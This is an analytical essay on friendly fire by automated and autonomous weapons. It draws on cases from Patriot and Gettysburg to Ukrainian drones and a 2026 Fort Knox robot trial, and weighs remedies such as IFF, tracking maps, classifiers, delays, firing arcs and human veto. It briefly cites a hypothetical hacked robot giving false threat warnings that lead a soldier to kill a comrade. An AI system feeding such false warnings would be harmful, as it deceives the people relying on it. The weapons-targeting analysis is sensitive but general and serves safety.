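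Hawley acknowledged in 2017 that the Army had at least accepted that the system could be wrong. But the Army had not lengthened training much, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Crews still made mistakes like those of 2003 in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Phalanx and the USS *Missouri*

On February 25, 1991, Iraqi forces fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards the battleship USS *Missouri* in the Persian Gulf. *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses a missile's radar. In the usual account, the Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in an automatic mode when it locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds struck *Missouri*, but nobody died.

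If that account is right, the gun fired at a harmless cloud, and a friendly ship was in the line of fire. Better identification of ships would not have helped unless the gun also had a rule against firing towards them. The farmhouse example has the same problem.

### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

Humans were much more involved in the US Navy's most thoroughly documented recent case. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was defending the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from the Houthi movement in Yemen. In the early hours of December 22, local time, the *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets coming in to land on the carrier. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

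*Gettysburg* has the Aegis combat system, which can fire automatically, but the captain made the decision to shoot. His crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), people on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system had tagged the jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly". The IFF equipment and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was down, so they presumably gave too much weight to the jets' missing IFF replies.

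The problem affected more than one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was "across the board", according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. A thousand identical robots could suffer the same kind of correlated failure, but each ship also had a crew who could question what the screen showed.

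That did not help enough on *Gettysburg*. Investigators found that sailors across the carrier's group had the information and time to prevent the shooting, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and people did not challenge one another's mistakes as they should have. After someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," the officer in charge of the group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

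The case suggests that automation is not to blame for every mistaken shot by a highly automated weapon. It also gives little reason to expect human approval to solve the problem, since the person who approved the shot had a poor understanding of the situation, partly because of the machine.

### The 2026 fighting with Iran

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, local time, during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). The Wall Street Journal reported that a single pilot had fired three missiles, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*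 (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which sounds like a missile battery.

If so, a person made the mistake, and no weapon engaged automatically. Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and one had killed six American soldiers the day before. Binnie (2026) reports in *Iran conflict 2026* that three Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that their own raid had caused the confusion, though they had an obvious reason to take credit. A former US fighter pilot found the incident perplexing because an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. He added that even a missing IFF signal does not justify attacking aircraft that show no hostile intent. A return-fire rule would have spared the F-15s if they were just flying past, as it would have spared the goatherd on the cliff.

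On December 4, 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. CENTCOM's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to Pavithran (2026), in *F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz in 'friendly fire' incident*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed, without evidence, that the United States had hit its own jet on purpose. CENTCOM has not disclosed the sequence of events, so the case cannot yet count for or against automation. (The Pentagon has also announced that it will use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire" from now on.)

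### Is the ground harder than the sky?

Aircraft are in most ways easier to identify than ground troops. Military aircraft carry transponders, and planners give them routes and heights. White described a system of "airborne highways" that kept the planes over Iraq apart. Infantry have nothing comparable for every soldier, and hills and buildings hide them from one another. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for its return when Patriot shot it down. A patrol that has wandered off its route at night is harder to identify than that aircraft was.

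An object's movement can also help air defence software identify which side it belongs to. In 2003 only Iraq was firing ballistic missiles at coalition troops, so correctly identifying an object as a ballistic missile was nearly enough to tell who had launched it. Correctly identifying incoming rifle fire is much less informative, because both sides fire rifles. A robot could therefore classify gunfire more accurately than Patriot classified aircraft and still attack more friendly forces.

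Supervision is probably harder in ground combat as well. Patriot operators worked inside a van and had no other task, while a soldier supervising a robot may be under fire, trying to find cover and watching several other people.

The Defense Science Board estimated that, with 60 Patriot units in the region and 41,000 flights, there were millions of occasions on which a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft. A ground robot with a machine gun would have far fewer friendly troops within range, and a platoon leader may know where most of them are. The robot may also be close enough for a camera to pick out uniforms or a signal, which a radar track does not show. But an army might deploy thousands of robots, and the troops near them would not have ejection seats, which saved all nine aircrew in the shootdowns of 2024 and 2026.

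The best reason to expect ground robots to do better is that they can often wait longer before firing. Patriot has to fire before a missile arrives. A robot that returns fire acts after the first burst and can prevent only the next one, so waiting a few seconds will often do much less harm than it would for a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile. *Gettysburg* shows that people can waste the time they have, and a bare return-fire rule makes no use of that time.

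## Drones and armed ground robots in current use

So many drones fly over the front in Ukraine that soldiers often can't tell whose they are and sometimes treat every one as Russian, a rule about as crude as a return-fire rule. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported this in May 2026, summarising a Business Insider report based on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers.

### Shooting at anything that flies

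Some soldiers shoot at drones, and others jam the drones' radio frequencies. Jamming has no effect on a drone steered through a fibre-optic cable, so soldiers cut the cable with scissors, knives or their bare hands. One soldier said that everyone in the unit carries scissors for this.

Friendly fire and friendly jamming are among the main causes of equipment losses at the front, according to Mykyta Rozhkov, who handles business development at Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of drones and weapons. He thought the chaos of war justified them, and said it may be better to shoot down something that looks like a drone and is flying towards you from less than 100 metres away.

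Rozhkov's rule is based on what the object looks like, where it is heading and how close it is, but not on whose it is. At 70 km/h a drone covers 100 metres in about five seconds, which is too short to radio the neighbouring unit and find out whose it is.

Soldiers sometimes down a friendly drone by accident, and some knowingly take that risk, in some cases out of fear. Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian drone operator quoted by Sandboxx, said that infantry sometimes jam every frequency they can "because they're scared". This can bring down any radio-controlled drone in range, including those that pose no threat to the person using the jammer.

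Russian troops seem to have the same problem. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, which cites The Moscow Times, Russian fire groups often don't know the flight paths of friendly drones. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian outlet with a motive to publicize Russian mistakes, but Ukrainian soldiers describe much the same problem on their own side.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the drones each side loses to its own forces. Odessa Journal's *'Aerorozvidka' and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe* reports that Ukrainian developers launched a system in 2023 to tell their own drones from the enemy's, so the problem is at least that old.

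### Why the mistake is tolerable

If nine out of ten drones flying towards a trench are friendly, the break-even ratio from the earlier section, (1 − *p*)/*p*, is one ninth. Shooting at all of them then makes sense only if losing a friendly drone is less than a ninth as bad as letting an enemy drone through.

When drones are cheap, it can be worth shooting down every one that approaches a trench, even if most are friendly. Suppose each drone costs $500, nine in ten are friendly, and one in five enemy drones that get through kills a soldier. For every ten drones that approach, the soldiers in the trench destroy $4,500 worth of their own side's equipment and prevent an average of 0.2 deaths, or $22,500 per life saved. These numbers are made up, but the conclusion would hold even if they were quite different.

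If soldiers took the place of the drones, a ratio of one ninth would be far too low, because a friendly soldier's life is worth as much as the life that the shot protects. The ratio would have to be at least 1, and much higher if the patrol could take cover for a few seconds and lose little by doing so.

A drone shot down by mistake doesn't normally shoot back, so *r* is close to zero in the model of friendly forces returning each other's fire, and the incident ends with the loss of the drone. When two friendly infantry units shoot at each other, the exchange may continue.

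Losing a drone also disrupts its mission, which might be watching for an ambush or attacking a Russian gun. Pilots therefore sometimes message neighbouring units with the time and direction of a flight, and Ukraine's battle-management network, Delta, has a layer for tracking the country's own drones. Rozhkov's rule would look much worse if drones were much more expensive or carried wounded soldiers.

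### Tower 22

The case for shooting at unknown drones is that a hostile one can kill soldiers if it gets through. On January 28, 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, and killed three American soldiers. The US government blamed Iran-backed militias.

Baldor and Madhani (2024) reported the next day, in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, that an American drone had been returning to the base at about the same time. Two anonymous officials told them that, according to preliminary accounts, troops may have confused the two drones, so nobody tried to shoot down the attacking one. If so, the troops made the opposite error from the soldiers in Ukraine, because they mistook an enemy drone for a friendly one and held fire.

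The Army's investigation found a more complicated sequence of events. The Washington Post obtained a heavily censored copy of the report, and Stars and Stripes (2025) carried the Post's account. At 5:30 a.m., the crew in the base's operations centre watched the American drone finish its flight. A minute later, an unknown object appeared on radar, approaching from the south. The crew were using their best camera to follow the friendly drone as it landed. About four minutes after the object appeared, it exploded among the living quarters.

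Investigators blamed the crew and their leaders for a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Crew members said they hadn't seen the attacker on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. Watching the friendly drone may have distracted them, and the militia may have timed its attack for the landing. So the American drone did contribute, but apparently by drawing everyone's attention, and there is little sign that anyone looked at the attacker and decided it was friendly. (The Army withheld more than half of the 4,500 pages, so this could still change.)

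Tower 22 is weak evidence for making weapons fire faster. Four months before the attack, the Army had turned down the base's request for a system that could shoot drones down, so the base had only electronic equipment for disabling them or disrupting their flight. A return-fire rule would have been useless because the attacker's first shot was the explosion. Rozhkov's 100-metre rule would have left the crew a few seconds at most to react.

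An order to take cover could have saved lives, and giving one did not require knowing whose drone it was. A false alarm would have disturbed the sleep of 350 people. The night crew were worn out from 12-hour shifts, and the soldier in charge was an enlisted leader whose team "did not feel fully empowered" to make important decisions. A machine that sounded the alarm for every unknown object would have had neither problem. It would also have gone off for birds that looked enough like drones, and people might have started ignoring it, but that failure is much easier to accept than a machine shooting at the wrong target.

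### Robots on the ground

Ukraine's ground robots deliver ammunition, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and attack Russian positions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine deploys combat robots into kill zone, Business Insider says* (2026). Most of these jobs involve no shooting. When an armed robot does attack, as far as is publicly known, a remote operator normally watches through its cameras, aims and fires, so a person decides when to shoot rather than the robot following an engagement rule.

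Friendly fire seems to be less of a problem for these robots than for flying drones. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company that makes them, acknowledged some friendly-fire errors but did not think soldiers deliberately shot at its machines out of confusion. UNIAN reported that Oleh Fedoryshyn, the company's head of research and development, called the incidents small accidents.

This is only partly reassuring. Fedoryshyn's company sells the robots, and he seems to have been talking about soldiers hitting robots, not how often robots hit soldiers. The accidents may also have stayed small because of how people currently use the machines. When a nervous sentry shoots at a supply robot, the army loses only the robot, but a robot with a machine gun and a return-fire rule would shoot the sentry.

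A robot may well draw more friendly fire than a soldier would. It can't shout a password, and a sentry who doesn't know it is coming has good reason to fear it. Soldiers might also shoot at an unidentified robot more readily than at an unidentified person because they think a mistake will destroy only a machine, which is the same reason Rozhkov's rule is sensible. For a robot with a return-fire rule, that habit would raise *p*, the friendly share of incoming fire.

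Rozhkov's company makes the Burya, a robotic turret for a 40-millimetre grenade launcher, according to The Air Current. His rule of thumb is reasonable for a soldier with a shotgun and a drone overhead, but a turret that applied the same rule to approaching people would be very dangerous to every returning patrol.

Ukraine is also deploying turrets that can find and destroy fibre-optic drones autonomously, though their crews may not always let them, according to ThreatCluster's *Ukrainian Forces Face Drone Losses from Friendly Fire*, a brief digest of press reports. Such a turret could apply Rozhkov's rule faster and more accurately than a frightened soldier, and shooting down the wrong drone would still usually be an acceptable mistake. But drones near a trench fly low, so bullets that miss one can hit people in a friendly position behind it, much as rounds from the Phalanx gun hit *Missouri*.

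### Who picks the target

Flying drones have gone further towards autonomy than ground robots. According to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarizes New York Times reporting, both sides in the war in Ukraine field drones that can increasingly fly, search for targets and strike with little human control, and some complete the last seconds of an attack on their own. *Ukranian Drones* describes drones with autonomous capabilities as a routine part of the war. Their equipment is fairly modest by its account, with software trained on large data sets and often run on a cheap off-the-shelf computer such as a Raspberry Pi.

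Jamming is the most common reason for automating the last seconds of a drone's attack. A pilot flies the drone towards the enemy, finds a vehicle on the video feed and marks it. The software then keeps the vehicle in the centre of the picture and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon.

A drone like this can hit its own side in two ways. The pilot may mark a friendly vehicle by mistake, and the software will then attack it. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack, whereas the pilot of an ordinary drone could still notice a familiar marking at 50 metres and pull away. The pilot may also mark the right vehicle, but the software may lose it behind smoke or trees and switch to another nearby. Better tracking would help only with the second error.

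A drone that "hunts" picks its own target, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Whether it attacks friendly troops depends on what its software can recognise and where the pilot sent it. A Ukrainian drone sent ten kilometres behind Russian lines has very few Ukrainian troops to hit, but it could be a serious danger to its own side close to the front, where small groups from both armies may be hiding in neighbouring cellars.

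Press reports often fail to distinguish drones that choose their own targets from drones that a person controls. UNIAN reports that Russian soldiers have complained about new "autonomous" Ukrainian drones that they can't hear until the drones dive. It adds that these drones use AI and fibre-optic control. A drone controlled through a cable presumably has a human operator, so "autonomous" could refer to navigation, the final dive or the choice of target. Only in the last case would the drone itself select a friend or an enemy to attack.

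### The missing cases

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case from 2025 or 2026 in which an armed ground robot, or a drone with automatic terminal guidance, hit its own side's troops in combat, though little can be concluded from this.

One reason for the lack of reported cases is that remote operators still do most of the firing from ground robots, so there have been few chances for an autonomous error. But the reporting would probably be poor even if such errors were fairly common. An attack drone usually destroys itself along with whatever it hits. If jamming cuts the link, the pilot has no video of the last seconds and may not know what the drone struck. Survivors can't tell from an explosion whether a person or a program was steering.

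Investigators would also struggle to establish which side's drone had hit a soldier. Depleted uranium helped identify hits from American tanks in 1991, but drones leave no such convenient trace, particularly when both armies build them from the same commercial parts. FPV drones, which pilots fly using an onboard camera, may now cause up to 80% of Russian casualties, according to Economist figures cited by UNIAN. When drone casualties are so common, a soldier killed by a drone looks like an ordinary loss to enemy fire, and there is no obvious reason to open an inquiry.

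The people who do know have reasons to keep quiet. Neither army wants to tell the other which of its weapons fail, and manufacturers don't want to put orders at risk. UNITED24 Media reports that Russian soldiers who shoot down their own side's drones pass off the wreckage as Ukrainian to collect a reward. If that is true, Russian records list some friendly fire incidents as successful shootdowns of Ukrainian drones.

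Even a reliable count of zero friendly-fire incidents would be little evidence of low risk without figures for how many attacks the software carried out and how many friendly troops were close enough to be hit. Neither army publishes those figures.

### Fort Knox, October 2026

The US military has been more open about one recent trial, although it involved no live enemy. On October 15, 2026, four driverless vehicles searched a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky, for enemy targets. The vehicles came from RACER, a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme that develops software for driving across rough country.

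*Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes a test in which an operator gave four vehicles their mission after a simulated warning from satellite images. One vehicle started up a hill while the other three stayed back. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two others moved up in support, and a simulated rocket then hit a target about 300 yards away.

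Three of the vehicles carried drones, which could take a closer look or attack. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes Jason Gregory of DARPA, who said that the movement and the detections were all autonomous, but "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger." The robots at Fort Knox therefore have a human in the loop for the decision to fire, unlike the robot at the tree line, which returns fire on its own.

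The protection that approval gives depends on what the operator can see. Each detection reached the operator as a cropped image of what the robot had seen, according to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which draws on the Army's own account. A good image may be enough to recognise a vehicle's model, but it won't show that a friendly patrol left its route an hour ago, and cropping removes some of the surroundings that might have hinted at this. The operators at Fort Knox could also follow the movements and communications of all four robots from a control room, while an operator in the field with a tablet would have less information.

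The robots also had time to wait. The lead vehicle stopped on the hill until it got its orders, with nobody beside it who could be killed in the meantime. US European Command, which asked for the trial, wants to send robots ahead of its own front line to find enemy forces. That is one of the better places to use them for avoiding friendly fire, because few friendly troops should be there. The exceptions are returning scouts and lost patrols, who are also the most likely to meet a robot that nobody told them about.

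A technician at the trial told the Army that soldiers could mount machine guns, drones or rockets on the same vehicles. If a vehicle carried a machine gun alongside a squad on foot, waiting for approval would put soldiers at risk, and there would be pressure to remove the approval step. Removing it might not take much engineering, since the vehicles already move, detect and track on their own.

The Army has published no figures for hits, misses or response times, OKDIARIO reports, so nobody outside the programme can tell how often the software would have marked a friendly vehicle as a target. DARPA says soldiers had used RACER vehicles in a mock battle at the National Training Center in November 2025, but for long-range reconnaissance. It planned another trial for December 2026 to find out what soldiers think of the system, and no results were public as of December 5.

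## Better identification and holding fire as remedies

A robot that shoots back at every source of fire would hit fewer friendly troops if it could check who was shooting, or if it waited long enough for someone to find out. Armies already ask soldiers to do both. But both are harder in the confused conditions where friendly units are most likely to fire on each other.

### What an identity check is worth

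In the earlier illustration, a robot that answered 1,000 bursts attacked its own side 20 times when 2% of the bursts were friendly, and 150 times in the town, where 15% were. A check that recognised 90% of friends and blocked the shot would cut these attacks from 20 to 2, and in the town from 150 to 15.

The check will also mistake some enemies for friends. If it does so 5% of the time, the robot holds fire on 49 of the 980 enemies in the first case and on about 43 of the 850 in the town. A 90% recognition rate for friends may also be too optimistic for a town at night. If the confusion lowers it to 60%, the robot still attacks 60 of the 150 friends.

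| Case | Friends attacked without the check | Friends attacked with it | Enemies wrongly spared | Enemies spared per friend saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of fire from friends, 90% recognised | 20 | 2 | 49 | 2.7 |
| 15% of fire from friends, 90% recognised | 150 | 15 | 43 | 0.3 |
| 15% of fire from friends, 60% recognised | 150 | 60 | 43 | 0.5 |

The last column shows how many enemy bursts go unanswered for each attack on a friendly unit that the check prevents. This number is lower in the town, even when the check works badly, because there are many more friendly units to save. In the ordinary case, the check is worth having if attacking a friendly unit does more than 2.7 times as much harm as leaving an enemy burst unanswered, and most commanders would surely say that it does.

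A check can still make the robot seem safer than it is. In the town with 60% recognition, friends make up about 7% of the robot's remaining targets (60 of roughly 870), more than three times their share in the ordinary case with no check.

These figures also depend on the false assumption that the friendly troops who shoot at the robot are typical. A patrol that has a working radio and knows where it is seldom fires on its neighbours. The patrols that do are more often lost, newly arrived or out of contact, and an identification check is likely to miss them. A manufacturer could accurately measure a 90% identification rate in an exercise and still get a far lower rate among the friendly troops who fire on the robot.

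### Locators, transponders and maps

A gunshot locator gives the shooter's position, and sometimes the type of weapon, but not whose side the shooter is on. To find that out, the robot usually has to compare the position with a map of friendly units. Because the average error at Aberdeen's longest range was 70 metres, a cautious engineer might forbid the robot to fire within 70 metres of any friendly unit on the map. The robot would then hold fire across a circle of about 1.5 hectares around each unit, roughly two football pitches, and in a town that circle could easily contain an enemy squad too.

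With coded IFF, the robot would send a query along the line of fire, and a friendly soldier's transponder would compute the reply with a secret key. Silence is much harder to interpret than a correct reply, because it may mean an enemy, a flat battery, a wall in the way, a jammer, an out-of-date key or a broken transponder like the Tornado's.

The shooter may also be an ally who never had a transponder. The Afghan militiaman beside Pat Tillman and the police auxiliaries in Diyala are unlikely to have carried American ones. If a third of the friendly troops in the town are allies without the equipment, and it works 90% of the time for everyone else, it recognises only 60% of friends overall, so the pessimistic row of the table is possible even with good technology.

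A captured transponder protects an enemy for as long as its key is valid. Changing keys often shortens that period, but any friendly patrol that misses a change falls silent. Direction is a problem too. A signal that spreads over three degrees is about 16 metres wide at 300 metres, so a friend in one house may answer for an enemy in the next. (Holding fire might be right anyway, with a friend that close.)

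Friendly-force tracking needs no reply from the shooter, but the positions on the map are always somewhat old. A patrol that walks at 4 km/h and reports every five minutes can be 330 metres from its last reported position, which is about the distance between the two patrols in the night scene. Jamming can stop the reports. False satellite-navigation signals are arguably worse, because they can put a patrol in the wrong place on a map that looks up to date.

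According to UNIAN, Ukraine's Delta system shows both Russian targets and Ukrainian drones, so a soldier who checks it may be able to avoid shooting down a friendly drone. But the drone's crew has to enter the flight in Delta first, and the soldier in the trench needs a connection and time to look when the drone is perhaps five seconds away.

Radio signals are a poor way to identify friendly drones. Baker reports in *Ukraine's electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic* that Russia's Zala and Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drones have used the same frequencies, so a detector that recognised only the frequency couldn't tell them apart.

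### Warning units before they meet

Maps become more useful when software compares them with a plan. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) describes a program that tracks the reported positions of soldiers, vehicles and robots and warns their commander when something threatens them or the plan. One of its thirteen kinds of alert is for fratricide.

Two situations trigger it. The first is a request for fire, such as a call for artillery. If friendly units are within a set distance of the target, the program warns the requester and requires confirmation. If the requester confirms, the program also warns everyone near the target.

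The other trigger is two friendly units coming close to each other. An alert based on distance alone would sound almost constantly, since friendly units normally operate within range of one another, so Wilkins and colleagues used the boundaries that an army plan assigns to each unit. The program raises no alert while two units stay inside their own areas, even if they could hit each other. It raises one when a unit strays into another's area and comes within weapons range.

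They tested the program on a simulated operation, with the last 90 minutes in high detail. From more than 45,000 events, the battalion commander's copy produced 78 alerts over the whole operation, including nine for fratricide. A company commander's copy produced 36, including four for fratricide. Military experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts not worth sending, and none of those was in the most urgent category, which includes fratricide. Alerts appeared within two seconds of the report that triggered them.

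One sequence closely resembles the story of the lost patrol. At 7:58 the company's copy warned that a platoon was a kilometre off its route. At 8:05 the company's and battalion's copies both warned that it was dangerously near a platoon from another company. A commander who acted on the first warning would have had seven minutes to correct the problem before the second, more time than any check that begins with a gunshot can offer.

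The program would not catch the farmhouse example, though. The platoon and the robot's patrol are both where the plan put them, so neither has crossed a boundary, but the platoon's missed shots still fly over the robot. Wilkins and colleagues left for future work the problem of units that face the wrong way inside their own boundaries.

The program also relies on satellite positioning and a working network. It can raise an alert when a unit's position is unknown, but it can't locate the unit. Even accurate positions can mislead a robot if its map shows a whole squad as one dot. If ten soldiers are strung out along a curved road, their average position may be in a field where nobody is standing, and the robot would protect that spot.

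These alerts go to a person, partly because the intended users didn't want to hand decisions to a machine. An engineer could also connect the alerts to the robots, so that an alert stopped two neighbouring units' robots from firing towards each other. That would need some changes, because the program suppresses repeat alerts about the same unit for two minutes to avoid annoying the commander, while a robot would have to hold fire throughout.

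### Cameras and models that combine evidence

Cameras can help with friends who carry no equipment, if the software can tell them from the enemy. Recent tests are mostly about an easier problem. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran a general-purpose image model on 289 pictures of vehicles cropped from three videos from Ukraine. It chose the right type of vehicle 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and only 45% on the third, depending on the quality of the footage. The labels were functions such as "military truck" or "self-propelled artillery", so even a perfect score would not have shown whose trucks they were. (Nor was the model meant to be the best possible classifier. Alblas and colleagues wanted one whose errors they could study.)

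Camouflage makes recognition even harder. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained software on pictures of 15 kinds of uncamouflaged military vehicle, including the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90. It did substantially worse on real photographs of vehicles under branches, nets or special sheeting. Most of those vehicles were still plainly visible at close range, and the difficulty was telling similar types apart. If one side in a war drives Leopards and the other drives T-90s, software that confuses the two would mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones, or the reverse.

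Stein and colleagues then used image-generating AI to add camouflage to the training pictures. On a standard 100-point measure of detection accuracy, scores rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. Scores for sheeting designed to defeat several kinds of sensor rose by only 4.4 points, even after extra training of the image generator. The method is promising for preventing friendly fire because an army can photograph its own camouflaged vehicles as often as it likes, although the enemy can use the same kinds of netting.

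Any such training also goes out of date. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives changes in uniform as an example of how a classifier can lose accuracy during a war. If an allied brigade arrives in an unfamiliar camouflage pattern, software that recognised earlier friendly troops may not recognise the brigade's soldiers as friendly.

None of these tests measured how often software mistakes a friend for an enemy. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) does not even separate buses from tanks, putting both in a single class called "vehicle". No error rate for telling friend from enemy in ground combat in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, so the 90% and 60% in the table remain assumptions.

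A model that reasons over several sources could identify who is shooting more reliably than any single source allows. In the farmhouse example, it might combine the bullets' path with the plan, the radio traffic and the sound of the rifles, and infer that a friendly platoon is shooting at the house.

The available tests of such models' military judgement deal more with law than with telling friend from foe. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) asked 21 commercial language models 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and found critical gaps. In *WARBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92% for compliance with the rules, and newer models may well score higher. But the tested models' decisions became much worse when one side was far stronger, or in cities and mountains, where units also lose sight of each other.

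The most common violations in *WARBENCH* were disproportionate force and attacks on protected sites. Friendly fire wasn't among the named types. The same model refused to answer 8.1% of the time. A weapon needs a default action for when its model refuses to answer, and someone has to decide whether that default is to fire.

Combining sources helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 10% of friends independently, both miss only 1%, and attacks in the town fall from 150 to 1.5. If one jammer disables both the tracking map and the transponders, the second check doesn't help while the jamming lasts. Each extra connection also gives the enemy another way to hack the system. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which a hacked robot gives false threat warnings and the soldier teamed with it then kills a member of the platoon.

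### Letting the machine take the risk

A soldier who isn't sure who is shooting has to weigh the risk of killing a friend against the risk of dying. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a robot can hold fire whenever identification is doubtful, because it doesn't need to protect itself and a commander can sacrifice it. He adds that robots will eventually have better sensors than people, combine more information before shooting and be free of fear.

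Arkin is concerned with civilians, but his argument also applies quite well to friendly troops. Troops who survive the first few seconds can often clear up the mistake themselves, as Tillman tried to do with smoke. While it waits, the robot can move behind a wall, turn on a light, broadcast a challenge or report the burst of fire to every unit nearby.

Restraint also shortens the exchanges of fire described earlier. With four robots in earshot, the expected number of bursts had no limit. If waiting halved each robot's probability of answering a friendly burst, the average would fall to 2.5 bursts.

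Under stress, people tend to fit new information to what they already believe, and a program can have the same fault without any stress. If its designers had programmed it to assume that Kiska was full of Japanese troops, it could have treated every shot on the island as confirmation. Arkin's claim that robots need not share this failing is therefore less convincing than his previous one, though a robot could be designed to avoid it.

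Leys proposes a legal rule for crises between states, based on the idea that machines are expendable. In the proposal's example, a missile radar locks on to a swarm of drones patrolling a disputed border. The swarm is expected to lose between 5% and 10% of its drones. It may dodge, but it may not fire at the missile or the launch site until the missile has exploded. Waiting gives people more time to step in and leaves evidence that an attack happened.

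On the ground, a robot can't avoid friendly fire just by waiting until it has been hit, because the lost patrol really has hit it. The robot would have to keep holding fire until something other than the shooting indicated an enemy.

Leys also makes a sensible exception for attacks that threaten human life. But this exception covers the night scene, because the burst endangers the soldiers beside the robot. First-blow absorption would therefore protect the lost patrol from a robot operating alone, like the ones that searched the hill at Fort Knox, but not from the robot at the tree line.

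### What waiting costs

When a robot guarding soldiers waits before firing, it puts them at risk too. Suppose that waiting five seconds lets the enemy hit one extra soldier in every 50 attacks. Over 1,000 bursts in the ordinary case, the delay leads to about 20 more soldiers being hit and prevents at most 20 attacks on friendly units. The harm caused and prevented would be about equal if each of those attacks would have hit one person. In the town, 17 more soldiers are hit, but the delay could prevent up to 150 attacks, so waiting looks much better. The one-in-50 figure is invented, and the delay might not lead to any extra casualties in a patrol already behind a wall.

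Arkin's own advice makes this problem harder to avoid. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin recommends using such robots only in narrow, well-defined situations and alongside human soldiers. A robot alongside soldiers is often the one that can least afford to wait. (Arkin also called the recognition of targets an unsolved problem and supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.)

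Enemies can exploit a delay. If they learn that a robot always waits five seconds before firing, a gunman can shoot for four and then move. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) rates wrongly taking a fighter for a civilian as the most significant threat to a soldier, because the fighter can use the opportunity to attack. Taking a fighter for a friend is just as dangerous, and a gunman may pose as one by shouting in the right language or throwing the right colour of smoke.

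Not every machine is expendable, either. A robot carrying a wounded soldier must protect its passenger, and a platoon's only armed robot may be all that covers its retreat. Capture can also expose a robot's codes and software. An army with many cheap robots can practice Arkin's restraint much more easily than one with a few expensive ones.

### Limits on place, time and permission

Commanders can also restrict where a robot may shoot. Each soldier in a defensive position has a *sector of fire*, an arc of ground between a left and a right limit. Software or a mechanical stop can keep a robot's gun within such an arc, which ideally covers only ground that is off limits to friendly troops.

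The limit on where the robot may fire must account for whatever lies behind the target, because machine-gun bullets can travel well over a kilometre. In the farmhouse example, an arc that protected the platoon would forbid the robot to shoot at the house at all, leaving the enemy inside safe from fire on that side. Arcs also go out of date when units move. If the radio fails, the robot keeps its old arc, and a friendly platoon may have advanced into it.

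A weapon can follow a time limit without radio contact because it needs only a clock. Leys proposes an "auto-off" for weapons that have lost contact with their commanders. In the example, an autonomous submarine that receives no communication for 72 hours stops hunting enemy ships and returns to a defensive setting. Leys accepts that it may then miss lawful targets. This would not be enough for ground robots, because a defensive setting usually permits firing in self-defence, which is how the robot comes to shoot the lost patrol. After the deadline, the robot would also have to stop returning fire, at least when it was alone, and so could not fight back if the enemy attacked.

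Human approval can catch errors that these limits miss. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes an arrangement in which the operator and the machine can each veto an attack. A protected person is harmed only if both wrongly approve the attack, but a veto from either one also spares a real enemy.

In the town with 60% recognition, if the operator catches 70% of the friends that the machine misses, attacks on friends fall from 60 to 18. If the operator also wrongly blocks 10% of the machine's attacks on enemies, the number of enemies spared rises from about 43 to 123. That is still a reasonable trade-off, with roughly two more enemies spared for each friend saved. It assumes, as before, that the operator has information that the robot lacks.

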